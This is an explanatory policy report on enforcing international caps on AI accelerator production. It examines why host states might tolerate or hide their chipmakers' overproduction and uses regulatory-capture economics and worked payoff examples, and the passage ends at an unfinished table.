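# Host-state complicity and the limits of national inspectorates in enforcing chip production quotas

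## Chip production quotas and the two kinds of inspectorate

An output quota on AI chips is an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators a state's factories may make in a given period. AI accelerators are the chips used to train and run large AI models, and developers of the most capable models need thousands of them at a time. Because the chips are expensive, physical and difficult to make, some researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development have proposed limiting the supply, which would require someone to check the factories.

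The obvious candidate to enforce a quota is the host state, meaning the state where a chip factory, or fab, is located and whose law governs it. It has the legal powers and the local engineers. But it may also gain when its own chipmaker sells more than the agreement allows, especially if that chipmaker is a national champion, a firm whose success the state treats as a national interest whether or not it owns shares. Host-state complicity is a host state's choice to ignore, tolerate or direct its own firm's violation of the quota.

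### From wafer to finished accelerator

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on it, layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern with light. The copies are then cut apart into logic dies, which do the accelerator's computing. Some dies fail, and the share that works is the fab's yield.

The logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it is paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that other firms make in other plants. Packaging joins the two. In chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the process used by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Testing follows, and then assembly into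 servers. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships.

Very few firms do any of this at scale. The figures below come from Epoch AI and, for memory, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Step | Main firms | Home of the firms | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
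| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of world output (2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of the market (second quarter of 2026) |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month (end of 2025) |

The state that hosts a plant is not always the firm's home state. TSMC, for example, also makes advanced wafers in Arizona. Packaging has begun to spread too, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*, as orders that TSMC cannot fill go to SPIL, Amkor and Intel.

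Some of these steps would be much more useful than others for counting accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A fab that makes accelerator dies therefore also makes many other chips, often on the same production lines, so an inspector could not work out the number of accelerators from its total output. The output of an HBM or CoWoS line is a better guide, because nearly all of it ends up in accelerators.

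These figures cover China poorly. Epoch AI's component data leave out Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese accelerator designers. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had 10% of the world market for ordinary working memory (DRAM) in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, but Counterpoint Research lists no share for it in HBM. Chinese buyers also stockpiled HBM. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone, just before new American export controls closed that market. Such stockpiles would complicate any quota, because companies could still build accelerators from parts bought before it took effect.

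Epoch AI reports that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. It also notes that, leaving aside companies owned by governments, no Asian company is worth more than TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix. Neither the Taiwanese nor the South Korean government could treat an inspection of these companies as routine.

### The draft agreement

The most concrete proposal for capping chip output is one paragraph in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. The treaty would begin with the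 United States and China and add other states later.

Under Article VI, a new Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate the monitoring of plants that make AI chips, from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. Every new chip would be tracked until it was installed in a declared data centre. Where tracking was not feasible, production would halt until the CTB declared that acceptable measures were in place. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment between them would need the consent of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body.

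Paragraph 7 gives the Executive Council the power to set a quota, saying it "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Scher and colleagues are worried about what arms controllers call breakout, in which a state that had stockpiled chips, or built up the capacity to make them, could leave the agreement and build a dangerous system before anyone could respond. The limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly. The paragraph does not specify a figure or a rule for dividing the total among states or fabs.

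The Council's first members are the United States and China. Its proactive decisions require consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the CTB, so under Article III as it stands, either country could veto a CTB decision about a fab on its own soil. Taiwan, where most of the production takes place, has no seat. Scher and colleagues suggest treating Taiwan as nuclear inspectors do. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

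Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and probably only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also judge monitoring feasible on technical grounds. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compare, two include caps on chip production and three include inspections of fabs, but none has both. (They class the monitoring in Article VI as production tracking.) They also set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would include a host state protecting its chipmaker.

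A cap on chip production is harder to check than a ban. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs, and judge that the technology for these inspections needs significant further work. They see no technical hurdle to verifying that a fab has shut down altogether, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal a restart. They therefore outline a complete moratorium on new AI chips as a separate plan. The notes to the online treaty text for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* present a ban as a fallback in case monitoring proves infeasible, and acknowledge that the world would lose whatever useful work the unmade chips could have done.

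### No quota is in force

As of early December 2026, no state has accepted a ceiling on the number of accelerators its fabs may make. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and diplomacy in 2026 has dealt with other issues. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for talks on AI safety at their September summit (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chips remain a subject of dispute between them (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

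The American chip rules now in force are export controls. They restrict which chips Chinese buyers may have (Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced one available under licence) but do not limit how many chips the world produces.

A quota is also not close to being adopted. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when AI companies proposed in September to slow the development of frontier models, Trump rejected the idea, and the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. A more recent plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have auditors check how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other uses, but it would not limit how many chips anyone makes.

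### What a fab would have to declare

Negotiators would first need to choose a unit for the quota. A count of chips is the easiest to verify, but a state could hold its count steady for years while the chips it shipped became more capable. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 for the H200. The draft agreement already measures computer clusters in H100-equivalents, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A quota could use the same measure, but this would lead to arguments over how to rate each new design. Negotiators would also have to decide when a chip counts as produced. With a lag of 16 weeks, a die from a September wafer would count toward one year's production and the finished accelerator toward the next.

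Scher and colleagues leave monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist, but the production steps suggest what the declarations would contain. A logic fab would report how many wafers it started for each design, its yield and its scrap. An HBM maker would report how many stacks it made and who received them. A packaging plant would report the dies and stacks it received and the working packages it shipped.

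Chipmakers closely guard most of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers and memory stacks go into accelerators by inferring the number of chips sold from the designers' revenue, then converting it using die sizes, yields and memory per chip. It has to estimate many of these figures too, because neither the designers nor TSMC publish them. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity either. The table's range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month has a spread of about 14% of its midpoint, even though nobody is trying to deceive the estimators. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect an overrun of a few percent, so enforcing a quota would depend on data from inside the plants and on who collects them.

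### Who inspects

A national inspectorate is an agency of the host state that checks fabs on its own territory. Governments run such agencies in many industries. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector on site. These inspectors can be present every day and call on domestic courts, but they answer to a government that may not welcome their findings.

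An international inspectorate answers to all the parties to an agreement and has its own staff and right of access. The IAEA, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, is the standard example. The CTB would match it only in part. For large training runs, the draft requires approval from on-site inspectors who represent the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) places the authority for independent verification with the members of the Executive Council, whom the CTB would help to coordinate. This arrangement is closer to rivals inspecting each other, as Washington and Moscow did under their missile treaties. Rivals have strong reason to inspect thoroughly, but their access also gives chipmakers strong reason to fear for their trade secrets.

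Scher and colleagues write that domestic efforts to gather existing chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if the host state could purposefully undermine them. They propose intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a suspect site. The same worry applies to fabs, although "undermine" can refer to quite different kinds of conduct.

### Degrees of complicity

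Suppose a fab has made 10% more accelerators than its quota allows, and the national inspectorate has reported full compliance. Other governments would see the same report in each of the following cases.

In some cases the state does not know that a firm is exceeding its quota, because the firm has deceived it, for instance by booking good dies as scrap. Strictly speaking, this is not complicity, and the remedy is stronger enforcement through more inspectors, better instruments, protection for whistleblowers, and fines large enough to deter firms. Foreign experts could help by training the national agency, which would welcome the help. But a state can also choose not to know, by keeping the agency small or sending inspectors to the wrong buildings, and training will not solve that problem.

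**The state knows about the surplus and tolerates it.** Inspectors or their superiors have seen it and let it pass. Adding staff would only increase the number of officials who know. A measurement that does not rely on the host state's data might help, such as HBM deliveries reported by a supplier abroad, as might an outside inspector with a right to enter the plant. Another option is to change the state's incentives so that it would lose more from exposure than it gains from the surplus chips. Since a tolerant state has usually not organised the concealment, its records may still contain the truth for someone with permission to read them.

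When the government itself has ordered the extra output, it also uses its own agencies to hide it. Customs files, electricity bills and the national inspectorate's reports may all be falsified to match, so checking one against another proves little. International inspectors would still be useful at declared fabs, but the surplus might come from an undeclared plant. Detection would then depend on satellites, intelligence services and foreign equipment suppliers. No domestic court will punish the offender, so other states have to respond, through sanctions or by threatening to leave the agreement themselves.

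The value of international inspectors depends heavily on how often each case would arise under a chip quota, which is unknown. Good national agencies might be enough if most violations came from firms deceiving their governments, but if states mostly tolerated or directed the violations, the money would be better spent on outside access and independent measurement. Choosing between these approaches requires estimating how strong a host state's reason to ignore violations would be, how far its inspectors would go along with it, and how much difference an international inspectorate would make.

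No chip quota exists to study, so the evidence is indirect. Economic models can be used to predict what a state with a stake in the violation would do, given assumptions about its gains and risks, but not to measure how lenient real agencies are. Statistical comparisons of local and central regulators can measure leniency, though mostly within single countries. The archives of Soviet whaling record what inspectors did when the state that employed them was breaking the rules, but they cover one industry under one unusual government. Oil and coffee exporters have had output quotas that their own governments had reasons to break, although those quotas were meant to support prices rather than safety. Nuclear safeguards have combined national accounting with international inspection for decades, but nuclear material is easier to define than an AI chip. Designs for inspecting fabs cover the right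 factories but have not yet been tried.

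## What a state gains from its chipmaker's extra output

A chipmaker spends most of its money on the fab and its machines before it sells anything. Once the line is running, making another wafer costs much less than the wafer sells for, so a firm that exceeds its quota keeps much of the extra revenue as profit. The host state can collect part of that profit as a shareholder or through taxes. It can also charge for permission to export the chips, or buy them for its own military and AI developers.

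The best-documented case is the United States, which since 2025 has taken shares in one chipmaker and a cut of another firm's sales. The documents concern subsidies and export controls. They are evidence of a motive to overlook violations, but none of them records a regulator doing so.

### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in Intel, an American chipmaker with its own fabs, at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive: $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American fabs, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme that supplies chips to the military. Intel put the stake at 9.9%, but has since issued more shares. It had 5,044 million outstanding on July 17 (Intel 2026), so the same holding would now amount to about 8.6%. The stake was worth about $61 billion at the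 share price's peak on June 22 and about $24 billion on November 6, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips 2026).

The government appoints no directors and has no special right to information. It has agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also holds a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to deter such a sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

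These formal rights probably understate the government's influence. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to think of the offer as a negotiation and told it to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms. A judge will hear the case on December 10. A government that can put this much pressure on a board could also press it to respect or ignore a quota.

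The deal also left the Commerce Department with less information about Intel's fabs. The department normally pays CHIPS Act grants in stages, as companies prove they have reached agreed milestones. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the department had removed Intel's outstanding milestones in exchange for the shares and treated all of Intel's six projects as complete. Intel no longer has to report progress on those milestones. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the profits from that money. The shares it received in return gain value when investors expect Intel to sell more chips.

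### Subsidies, taxes and jobs

Other chipmakers still have repayment terms. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. A year earlier, 27 of the 40 projects then funded had "upside-sharing" agreements, under which the company shares its profits with the government once they pass a threshold. The department has since removed two of these agreements and revised a third. The government collects under these terms only in unusually profitable years, and selling above a quota would make for a profitable year.

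GAO notes that some awards also depend on minimum production levels. If a quota fell below the minimum in a fab's grant agreement, the company would have to break either the quota or the agreement, and the same government would have agreed to both.

Taxes give every host state a share of the profits from its chipmaker's extra output, even if it owns no stock. The US government also helps pay for chip plants before they earn profits it can tax. Congress has raised the tax credit for investment in these plants from 25% to 35% of the cost, for projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. The Treasury can expect to recover that money only if the plants make taxable profits.

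Jobs are a weaker motive for tolerating a small overrun, since making 10% more chips on existing lines takes few extra workers. Jobs would matter much more if the quota forced a company to close a line or cancel an expansion.

### A share of chip sales to China

The US government takes a percentage of some sales by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, although it owns no shares in the company. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Later that year the government allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a 25% cut. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers he had offered 15% after Trump asked for 50%, and that they had settled on 25%.

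The US government collects the money as a tariff, a 25% duty it has charged on certain advanced chips since January 15, 2026. National Law Review advises companies that bring H200s into the United States for re-export to China to plan for the duty. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect it, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

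So far the sums have been small. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, but an American official told Congress in July that very few had arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its most recent quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A quarter of that is $600 million. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same three months. The company has now stopped these shipments, so the arrangement currently brings in little or nothing.

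The government's cut could have become much larger. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25% cut of that would be $25 billion a year, slightly more than the government's holding in Intel was worth in early November.

This charge applies to exports to China, whereas a quota would cover chips for any buyer. Still, it shows that a state can profit from each additional chip without owning shares in the company. It also shows that states other than the host may have an interest in a surplus. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if TSMC exceeded its quota, an American company would sell the extra chips and the American government would tax the profits. The United States, one of the two powers overseeing the fabs under the draft agreement, would therefore have its own reason to be lenient with a Taiwanese plant.

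Trump has said publicly that he has thought about taking a stake in Nvidia as well. White House officials take the idea seriously, but as of early December he had not raised it with the company.

### Taiwan, China and Japan

Taiwan's government was a founding investor in TSMC. At the end of 2024, its National Development Fund owned about 6% of the company and had a representative on the board. The fund holds ordinary shares, which carry no special voting rights.

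The Chinese state invests in SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, through more than one shareholder. At the end of 2024, the state-owned Datang group held about 14% of SMIC, and the Big Fund, a national investment fund for the chip industry, held about 8%. Both had people on the board. These stakes give only a rough idea of the state's control, since the government can also influence which chips Chinese companies buy.

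Japan has put public money into Rapidus, a start-up founded in 2022 to bring advanced chipmaking back to the country. By late 2025 the government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion in support. It also planned to buy shares, including a "golden share" that would let it veto major decisions. Rapidus was aiming for mass production in 2027. If negotiators divided a quota by past output, Rapidus would receive almost nothing, and Japan would have paid for a fab it could barely use.

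### Why ownership is a poor measure

Suppose a company exceeds its quota and sells an extra $10 billion worth of chips, and half of that is profit before tax. The table shows what each of three kinds of claim would bring a government on its own. The first uses the percentage from the Nvidia deal, the second uses the US federal tax rate, and the third uses the percentage from the Intel deal.

| Claim | Calculation | Amount |
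|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 25% of $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Corporate income tax | 21% of $5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Shareholding | 9.9% of the $3.95 billion left after tax | $0.39 billion |

The shareholding is the most visible of the three but brings in the least. A government could sell all its shares and still keep most of its financial interest in the surplus.

The US government's stake in Intel is large for a government holding in a private company, but at $24 billion it equals only about a third of 1% of annual federal spending. Intel also makes few of the chips that a quota would cover, since most come from TSMC.

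The South Korean government owns almost nothing directly in SK Hynix or Samsung, although the national pension fund has a minority stake in each. Yet these two companies make most of the world's HBM, and chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024. A fall in memory sales would affect the country's trade balance, tax revenue and pensions. Anyone ranking governments by their shareholdings would put the United States well ahead of South Korea, but South Korea probably has more to lose from a strict quota. (Whether regulators treat publicly owned plants more gently is a separate question, and there are statistics on it.)

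Taiwan also has an interest in chipmaking beyond the industry's earnings. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a book published by Taiwan's representative office in Singapore, puts the island's share of the contract chipmaking market at over 78% and links the security of the world's chip supply to peace across the Taiwan Strait. If the industry protects Taiwan by making other countries depend on it, Taiwan needs to keep its share of world output. A quota that cut every producer's output by the same percentage would not change that share, but one that moved production to Arizona would reduce it, giving Taiwan a reason to resist even if TSMC earned just as much there.

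### The value of the chips themselves

A government may want extra accelerators for its own use. Secure Enclave exists because the US military wants a protected domestic supply of chips, and companies that develop AI for a government also need accelerators. A secret surplus would be worth most when other countries kept to their quotas, because nobody would be trying to match the advantage it gave.

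The size of the advantage depends on how long the cheating lasts. A state that exceeded its accelerator quota by 10% in one year would add much less than 10% to its computing power, because it would already have the chips from earlier years. After five years at that rate, it would have gained an extra half-year of production. This is one reason to worry more about a modest overrun that continues for years than about an overrun in a single year.

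China's behaviour in 2026 suggests that a government can value domestic chip production above access to better foreign chips. China had been refusing most deliveries of H200s before Nvidia stopped selling them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. If he is right, China gave up computing power in the short term to help its chipmakers grow. The Chinese government would therefore lose much more than the profit on the missing chips if a quota froze SMIC at its present size.

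A government's willingness to overlook extra chips also depends on who buys them. A government that would ignore extra chips for its own laboratories might prosecute a company that sold the same chips to a rival state. On November 16 the United States put security ahead of sales by its most important chip company, Nvidia, when it barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that this could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

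### Reasons to enforce the quota

A cap would make chips scarce, raising the price of every legal one. The effect could be large because demand has been growing fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to its latest quarter, while the draft agreement would allow only modest growth in the number of chips.

Suppose two states each have a quota of 30,000 accelerators. Accelerators sell for $60,000 each when total output is 60,000, and the price falls by $1,000 for every extra 1,000 chips. If both states comply, each sells $1.8 billion worth. If one makes 40,000, the price drops to $50,000. The state that cheated then sells $2 billion worth, and the other sells only $1.5 billion worth. If both make 40,000, the price drops to $40,000 and each sells $1.6 billion worth, less than the $1.8 billion from complying. Each state therefore wants the quotas enforced, but mainly against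 the other state.

This interest in high prices is strongest for Taiwan, the largest producer, because it would bear most of the loss if its own overproduction lowered prices. A small producer can increase its output while others bear most of the loss. On price alone, Taiwan should be more willing to enforce quotas than China or Japan.

The extra revenue from higher prices might go to the chip designers rather than the fabs, in which case Nvidia and the American treasury would gain more from the cap than Taiwan would. Scarcity also makes each illegal chip more valuable, so the quota that rewards compliance also increases the temptation to cheat. Whether the reward or the temptation is stronger depends on the chance of being caught and the penalty, and economists have models for that.

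Some governments also have critics at home who would gladly expose a violation. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the Commerce Department's files on H200 licences, and in December lawmakers questioned Huang about his deal with Trump. The administration could not keep the terms of a profitable arrangement secret. A hidden surplus would be harder for a legislature to find than a licence, but officials who had signed false reports would still have to worry about a later investigation.

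Almost every host state depends on foreigners to keep its fabs running. The Congressional Research Service notes that each stage of production uses equipment and materials from several places, and that unfinished chips often cross borders between plants. Taiwan, for example, needs ASML's machines and American customers. If the Dutch and American governments responded to a violation by holding back spare parts or orders, Taiwan could easily lose more than the profit on a few percent of extra chips. The threat is weaker against China, which already operates without ASML's most advanced machines and so has less to lose.

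## Economic theory of enforcement by a state with a stake

Economists explain law enforcement by comparing an offender's gains and expected losses. The same comparison applies to a state deciding whether to enforce a quota against its own chipmaker, although the state's gains and losses differ from the firm's.

### Deterring the firm

The standard account comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. A firm that cares only about its average profit therefore complies when pF is greater than G, where p is the chance of conviction, F is the fine and G is the gain from the violation.

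Suppose a chipmaker can make 100,000 accelerators above its quota and earn $20,000 on each, for a gain G of $2 billion. To deter this, the fine has to exceed $4 billion if inspectors catch half of all such violations, and $20 billion if they catch one in ten.

A large fine imposed rarely can cost a firm the same on average as a small fine imposed often, but the government needs fewer inspectors. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, a government saves money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. That would be hard to do with a national champion, because its government is unlikely to impose a fine that could ruin it, and the chipmaker knows this. Deterring such a firm therefore depends mainly on a high chance of detection.

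Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, given that preventing them costs money. He measures the net harm of an offence as the damage to others minus the offender's gain, then adds the cost of catching and punishing offenders. A host state could make this calculation honestly for a chip quota and still permit too many violations, because it would count its chipmaker's profits and its own inspection costs in full, while much of the danger from extra AI chips would fall on people in other countries.

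### How a firm captures its regulator

In Becker's model, the government tries to reduce the harm from crime. By contrast, Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which uses the state's power to keep out new competitors, weaken rival products and fix prices. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get what they want, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not.

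One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across 48 states, he found stricter limits where railway journeys were short, which made trucks a greater threat, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks.

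Stigler also shows that firms can influence how a government divides a quota. When the United States restricted oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. He attributes this to the political strength of small firms. A chipmaker could similarly lobby for a larger share of the national quota or for a generous way of counting its chips, so it might never need to break the rules.

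Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" is too strong. Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of the theory allowed for exceptions, with officials who weigh competing interests and do not always side with business. Peltzman has since stressed that even useful rules can favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Safety tests for new drugs, for example, cost a small company relatively more than a large one. The paperwork for a chip quota could likewise protect TSMC from smaller rivals, giving it a reason to support inspections.

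Stigler and Peltzman explain why a regulator might favour an industry, but say less about how it could do so without the government noticing. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled this with a firm, an agency and a legislature called Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not, and will overpay a low-cost firm that passes itself off as a high-cost one. The agency investigates and finds either the truth or nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found and report that the search failed, and the firm is willing to pay it to do so.

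Firms usually reward officials with favours rather than bribes. Laffont and Tirole mention jobs for officials who leave the agency, personal friendships, and favours that reach the agency through elected politicians. An industry can also refrain from criticising the agency in public. All of these cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If hiding a violation is worth $2 billion to a chipmaker, and it has to spend $10 to give officials a benefit worth $1, it can offer them benefits worth up to $200 million. The government would have to offer at least as much to get an honest report.

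Few governments would pay inspectors on that scale. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the government does better to reduce what the firm has at stake, even if this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), adds that interest groups have more power when they benefit from inefficient regulation. They measure this inefficiency by how much less the legislature knows than the firm. That gap would be wide in chipmaking, where firms keep their yields and wafer starts secret.

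Laffont and Martimort's model in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) shows that splitting monitoring among several regulators can limit the favours any one of them can do for the firm. For chips, one agency might count wafers while another tracks exports. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), considers public hearings, where advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that has sided with industry. Outside groups would find it hard to challenge a finding about a fab without seeing its production data.

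### Capture and complicity

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, so somebody in their model always wants to know the truth. They call this assumption "clearly an oversimplification", since companies also lobby legislators. Capture happens when a firm turns the agency against the aims of its own government, but when a host state is complicit, the agency is doing what its government wants.

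The remedies for capture can make complicity worse. A government with a captured agency should tighten its control over inspectors, for example by rotating them and rewarding those who find violations, but a complicit government could use the same control to stop them from reporting violations. Splitting the work between two agencies would not help if both answered to the same minister.

Other governments would receive the same clean report whether the firm had captured the inspectorate or the host state wanted the surplus hidden. The state's treatment of an inspector who does report a surplus is one clue to which is true. Any earlier silence was probably due to capture if the state promotes the inspector and prosecutes the firm, and was probably state policy if it moves the inspector to another job and classifies the report.

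### When a state gains from tolerating a violation

Becker's comparison can be adapted to the state. Let q be the number of extra chips and m the profit on each before tax, so the firm's extra profit is mq. If the tax rate is t, the treasury collects tmq and leaves the firm with (1 − t)mq. If the state also owns a fraction a of the firm, its part of the after-tax profit is a(1 − t)mq. Let v be the strategic value of each chip to the state, meaning any military or political benefit beyond the money.

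Against this, the state risks exposure. Let r be the chance that outsiders find out, and D the cost to the state if they do, through sanctions, lost supplies or the collapse of the agreement. A state that cares only about the average outcome tolerates the violation if

[t + a(1 − t)]mq + vq > rD.

The same 100,000 chips, at $20,000 profit each, earn the firm $2 billion. Suppose the tax rate is 20% and the state owns 10% of the firm, which is close to the American tax rate and the original American stake in Intel. The state then receives 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28 of the profit, or $560 million. If exposure would cost the state $4 billion, it prefers to enforce the quota only when the chance of exposure is above 14%. If each chip also has a strategic value of $5,000 to the state, its gain rises to $1.06 billion and the threshold to 26.5%.

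The table varies ownership and strategic value. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured v or D for a real host state.

| State's shareholding | Strategic value per chip | State's gain | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.40 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $0 | $0.56 billion | 14% |
| 10% | $5,000 | $1.06 billion | 26.5% |
| 100% | $0 | $2.00 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $34,400 | $4.00 billion | 100% |

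When the chips have no strategic value, the state is much easier to deter than the firm because the state receives only part of the profit. A 14% chance of being exposed and losing $4 billion would persuade the state in the second row to enforce the quota, but would not deter a firm that stood to gain $2 billion. An agreement can therefore work by threatening the state and leaving it to control its firm through domestic law.

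If the state attached a strategic value of $34,400 to each chip, it would break even on a violation that was certain to be exposed. Above that value, no amount of inspection would deter it unless the penalty also rose. A government that believed extra accelerators would decide a military contest could easily value them more highly.

The penalty also has to grow with the violation. If D stays at $4 billion and the surplus doubles to 200,000 chips, the required chance of exposure in the second row doubles to 28%. Delay also weakens the threat. At 5% interest, a $4 billion loss five years from now is worth about $3.1 billion today, which raises the required chance from 14% to about 18%.

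The condition also implies that a remedy for capture can encourage complicity. Suppose the state raises the tax on chip profits from 20% to 60% to give the firm less reason to cheat. The firm's after-tax gain from the surplus falls from $1.6 billion to $0.8 billion, so it has less to spend on influencing inspectors. But the state's gain rises from $560 million to $1.28 billion, and the required chance of exposure rises to 32%.

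### Fines that stay in the country

Governments usually punish companies with fines. Becker points out that a fine transfers money from the offender to somebody else, so society as a whole loses only the cost of collecting it.

If the state owns the whole company, it both pays and receives any fine it imposes. A $4 billion fine on a state-owned chipmaker makes the treasury $4 billion richer and the company worth $4 billion less. The fine may still deter managers whose pay depends on the company's profits, but it barely deters the state, which could announce a record fine, keep the extra chips and be no worse off.

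If the state owns only 10% of the firm and collects the same fine, it gains $4 billion in revenue and loses about $400 million on its shares. This gives the treasury a reason to look for violations, and a private firm that expects the fine will be deterred. But the state could also wait until the firm has made the chips, then collect both the tax and the fine.

To deter the state, a penalty has to take something away from it. The state could pay a fine to the other parties to the agreement, surrender the surplus chips, or receive a smaller quota in later years. If outsiders detect 14% of violations, the state would have to lose the value of about seven future chips for every extra chip they find, because it keeps its gain from the 86% they miss. A state that had already broken one quota might also break the smaller one, so cutting the quota only works if the other parties can check production.

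### What a second inspectorate adds

Suppose the national inspectorate has a 60% chance of finding a surplus and an international one has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, both miss it 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so at least one finds it 80% of the time.

If the national inspectorate is complicit, it reports nothing, and only the international inspectorate's 50% remains. If the international inspectors merely check the state's records, and those records leave out the extra chips, the chance is zero. They could check every entry and find no errors. (The IAEA also relies on accounts that states supply.)

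| Situation | Chance that the surplus comes to light |
|---|---|
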